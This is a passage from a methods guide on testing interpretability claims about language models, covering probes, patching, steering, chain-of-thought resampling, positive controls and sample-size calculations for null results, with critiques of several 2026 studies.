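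A probe can also show where to cut a chain of thought. *Why2Speak* probed a model's decision at four points in its reasoning. For the first three quarters, the probes did about as well as a text classifier (AUROC 0.64 to 0.68, against 0.631), but AUROC rose to 0.976 at the end. Continuations from a cut halfway through can therefore still reach different decisions, while those from a cut near the end might all agree.

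*Decodability is Not Causality* measured how much less effective an intervention is when it is chosen from a probe's weights alone. On judgments of truth, intervening on sparse-autoencoder features chosen partly for how they activate changed the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as intervening on the features most closely aligned with the probe.

### Studies that used several methods on the same decisions

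Published comparisons usually combine two of the three methods, or use steering in place of patching. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, introduced an error into one step of a correct chain of thought, removed everything after it and let the model continue. Gemma 2 9B followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on school mathematics, 22.3% on knowledge questions and 40.9% on hard reasoning tasks. Two human annotators found a rate of 24% on a random sample of the hard tasks, compared with 44% from the automatic labels, but the order of the three datasets stayed the same.

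Jia and Mu then trained probes to predict how the model would respond to an edit. The best probe for predicting whether it would silently ignore the edit was 79.4% accurate. But steering along the direction a probe had learned for whether the model follows an error changed its behaviour no more than steering along random directions did. They conclude that the type of behaviour can be read but not reliably controlled.

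The probe's accuracy may overstate how much there was to control. Always guessing "ignores the edit" would have been right 67.2% of the time, which implies that about half of the probe's data came from the mathematics set, where the model ignored 94.5% of edits. If so, guessing from the dataset alone would be right roughly 78% of the time, almost as often as the probe. If the probe's direction mostly identifies the kind of question, there is little reason to expect it to change how the model handles an edit. The probe did detect something more on knowledge questions, where it beat constant guessing by 21 points against human labels. On the hard reasoning tasks, it did 6 points worse than constant guessing.

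In *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), forcing models to answer early revealed a false negative from linear probes. The researchers used probes to predict the final answers of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, from partial chains of thought. They also cut the chains at the same points and forced the models to answer. Ordinary linear probes, which read a single token, were near chance at every layer and position. But on fairly easy questions, the forced answers often matched the final ones from the start of the chain, so the information must have been there. Attention probes, which combine activations from the whole chain so far, found it.

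This suggests checking any probe for a coming decision by interrupting the model and making it answer. If the model can give the answer, a probe at chance has missed something. If it can't, there may still be something for the probe to find, because the model's internal state may favour an answer that it doesn't give when forced. Boppana and colleagues didn't resample the chains, which they say can take too much compute with models of this size.

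Two sound methods may also disagree because they measure different effects. Bogdan and colleagues resampled sentences in 20 chains of thought to measure each sentence's total effect on each later one. They also blocked all attention to a sentence and measured how much the later tokens' probabilities changed, which is closer to a direct effect. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.20 and was positive in 19 of the 20 chains. For sentences fewer than five apart, where there is less room for indirect effects, it rose to 0.34. Sampling noise lowers both figures, as does any disruption from blocking attention the model normally uses. A sentence that scores near zero on one measure could therefore score high on the other.

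Even two versions of patching can disagree. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* patched multiple-choice questions in two ways, replacing either the whole activation at an answer option or only its component along a probe's direction for "correct". In one setting with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the answers appeared under different letters in the two prompts, but the patch still matched options by letter. Replacing the whole activation was much less effective than replacing the one component, perhaps because the whole activation also carried the content of a different answer.

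Makelov and colleagues treat this pattern as a warning sign of a dormant pathway, but the larger patch may also have changed something else that interfered. Patching from a prompt that differs only in correctness would help distinguish these explanations.

### Positive controls

A result of zero means little unless the same test can detect a real effect. The surest way to check is to plant an effect of known size. In the refund example, changing H lowers the refusal rate by 80 points. To test whether the analysis can detect a 10-point effect, an analyst can change H in a randomly chosen eighth of the runs, which lowers the overall refusal rate from 90% to 80%. Repeating the whole analysis on many such samples shows how often it detects the effect, including any losses from faulty labels or programming errors.

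The planted effect should resemble the suspected one. If the network stores the control variable in one place and H in two, noising the control will produce an effect, but noising A will still give zero. Only a control that is also stored in two places would show that the test misses effects when a variable is stored redundantly.

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, show how a positive control can change the interpretation of a null result. They tested whether Gemma 3 4B takes different risks after "realized" (settled) gains and losses than after "paper" ones, which are still open. A direction at layer 18 distinguished the two kinds of prompt, including new prompts written by another model. Steering either way along that direction raised the average wager by only 7 to 15 francs, on a scale from 1 to 1,000, and the median change was always zero.

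As a control, Walsh and Barkett steered the model while asking it directly whether each outcome was realized or paper. The share of outcomes it called realized rose from 14.0% to 19.8% when they steered one way and fell to 12.0% when they steered the other. Steering barely changed the model's judgment, so an unchanged wager is weak evidence about whether wagers depend on that judgment. Without steering, the model was right only 52% of the time, so it may never have formed a usable judgment. The control also had problems, including duplicated instructions in some prompts and a slightly different steering direction, and Walsh and Barkett treat it only as a diagnostic.

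The median of zero is also weaker evidence than it appears, since up to half of the wagers could still have risen. The comparison at each strength covered only about 480 of the 648 prompts, because many responses weren't in a valid format.

A positive control can itself fail. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested features that seemed to represent particular words. As a control, it removed the direction that should have mattered most for predicting each word, and counted how often the test detected the removal:

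| Model and layer | Controls | Detected | Control had the wrong effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 110 | 100% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 94 | 79% | 0% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 102 | 55% | 19% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 99 | 7% | 93% |

"Wrong effect" means the removal harmed predictions of the word less than predictions elsewhere. In the last row, the detection rate is low because the control was broken, not because the test was insensitive. At layer 4 of the smaller model, the removals had the intended effect, but the test still missed about a fifth of them. The paper uses the control only for the smaller model. According to the paper, the same score determines both whether a control is valid and whether the test detected it, so the detection rates for that model depend on this choice.

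The paper also keeps 191 features separate because their words appeared too rarely to test. For 141 of those features, the words didn't appear at all. Counting the 191 as zeros would have mixed missing measurements with negative results.

### The smallest detectable effect

The standard sample-size formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of runs an analyst needs. With n runs in each arm (changed and unchanged), a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power, it is:

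n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates and p̄ is their average. Power is another word for sensitivity. For 0.9 and 0.8, the top line is about 1.99 and the bottom line is 0.01, so the analyst needs 199 runs per arm. The same formula gives these figures when the unchanged refusal rate is 0.9:

| Refusal rate after the change | Fall | Runs per arm |
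|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 40 points | 20 |
| 0.70 | 20 points | 62 |
| 0.75 | 15 points | 100 |
| 0.80 | 10 points | 199 |
| 0.85 | 5 points | 686 |

Replay from the search produces the 40-point fall. Detecting the full effect of 80 points takes only five runs per arm by this formula, but an exact test, which is more reliable with such small samples, needs seven.

For other designs, the smallest detectable effect is roughly 2.8 times the standard error of the difference, and that standard error has to match the design. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), a study of how agents recover when a tool fails silently, reports smallest detectable effects of 17 to 23 percentage points for six null results, and rightly says that these nulls don't establish equivalence. For one of them, an instruction to always verify results, it gives 19 points. But the measured change was +2.6 points with a 95% interval from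 −2.6 to 7.9, which implies a standard error of 2.7 points and a smallest detectable effect of about 7.5. The larger figure seems to come from a formula for unmatched groups, whereas the interval uses the fact that both versions ran on the same tasks. Once the results are in, the interval shows more directly which effects remain possible.

### An upper bound on what remains

Sometimes the decision never changes in any replay. If the true flip rate is r, the chance of seeing no flips in n independent replays is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit with 95% confidence:

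r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of 5 replays flips the decision, the true flip rate could still be as high as 45%. That upper limit falls to 14% with no flips in 20 replays and 3% with none in 100. When n, the number of replays, is larger, the limit is approximately 3/n.

When Cox and colleagues removed the models' reasoning, 5 of the 20 model-task pairs showed no change in any of their 50 answers. Each of those zeros is still consistent with a true flip rate of up to 5.8%. Misleading reasoning changed between 14% and 38% of the answers in the same 5 pairs, so the answers could change and the experiment could detect it.

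The formula holds only if the replays are independent. Jia and Mu report that steering flipped none of 726 continuations in which the model had ignored the edit, and give an upper limit of 0.41%. But 726 is 11 times 66, and a related experiment in the paper used 11 steering strengths. If the same 66 continuations appear at each strength, the upper limit on the share steering can flip is 4.4%. They state that they had too few examples of self-correction to draw a conclusion about it. In their follow-up with eight directions at once, steering flipped 14 of the 57 continuations that had followed the error (24.6%, interval 15.1% to 37.1%). That is the highest rate among the many settings they tried, so a new sample would probably give a lower one.

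When a decision also varies by chance, a limit on the flip rate does not limit the effect of the changed step. The refund agent pays in 10% of unchanged replays, so some flips would occur even if the changed step had no influence. The analyst therefore has to compare replays with the changed step to unchanged replays. If the agent refuses in 90 of 100 replays in each arm, the observed difference is zero, with a 95% interval of about ±8 points. With 199 replays per arm, the interval is about ±6 points. When there are too many components to test separately, the random-group test from Kramár and colleagues can provide a limit for all of them.

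*What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which proposes standards for claims about how models explain themselves, says that a negative result supports only "not established". Such a result applies to one intervention at one site, with one outcome measure and one strength, so a report should name all four. For unit A in the refund example, the report could read: "Replacing A with its value from runs where H = 0 changed the refusal rate by 0 points (95% interval −6 to +6, 199 runs per arm). This test detects a 10-point fall 80% of the time. Replacing A and B together lowered the rate by 80 points, so the zero applies only to A, not to H."
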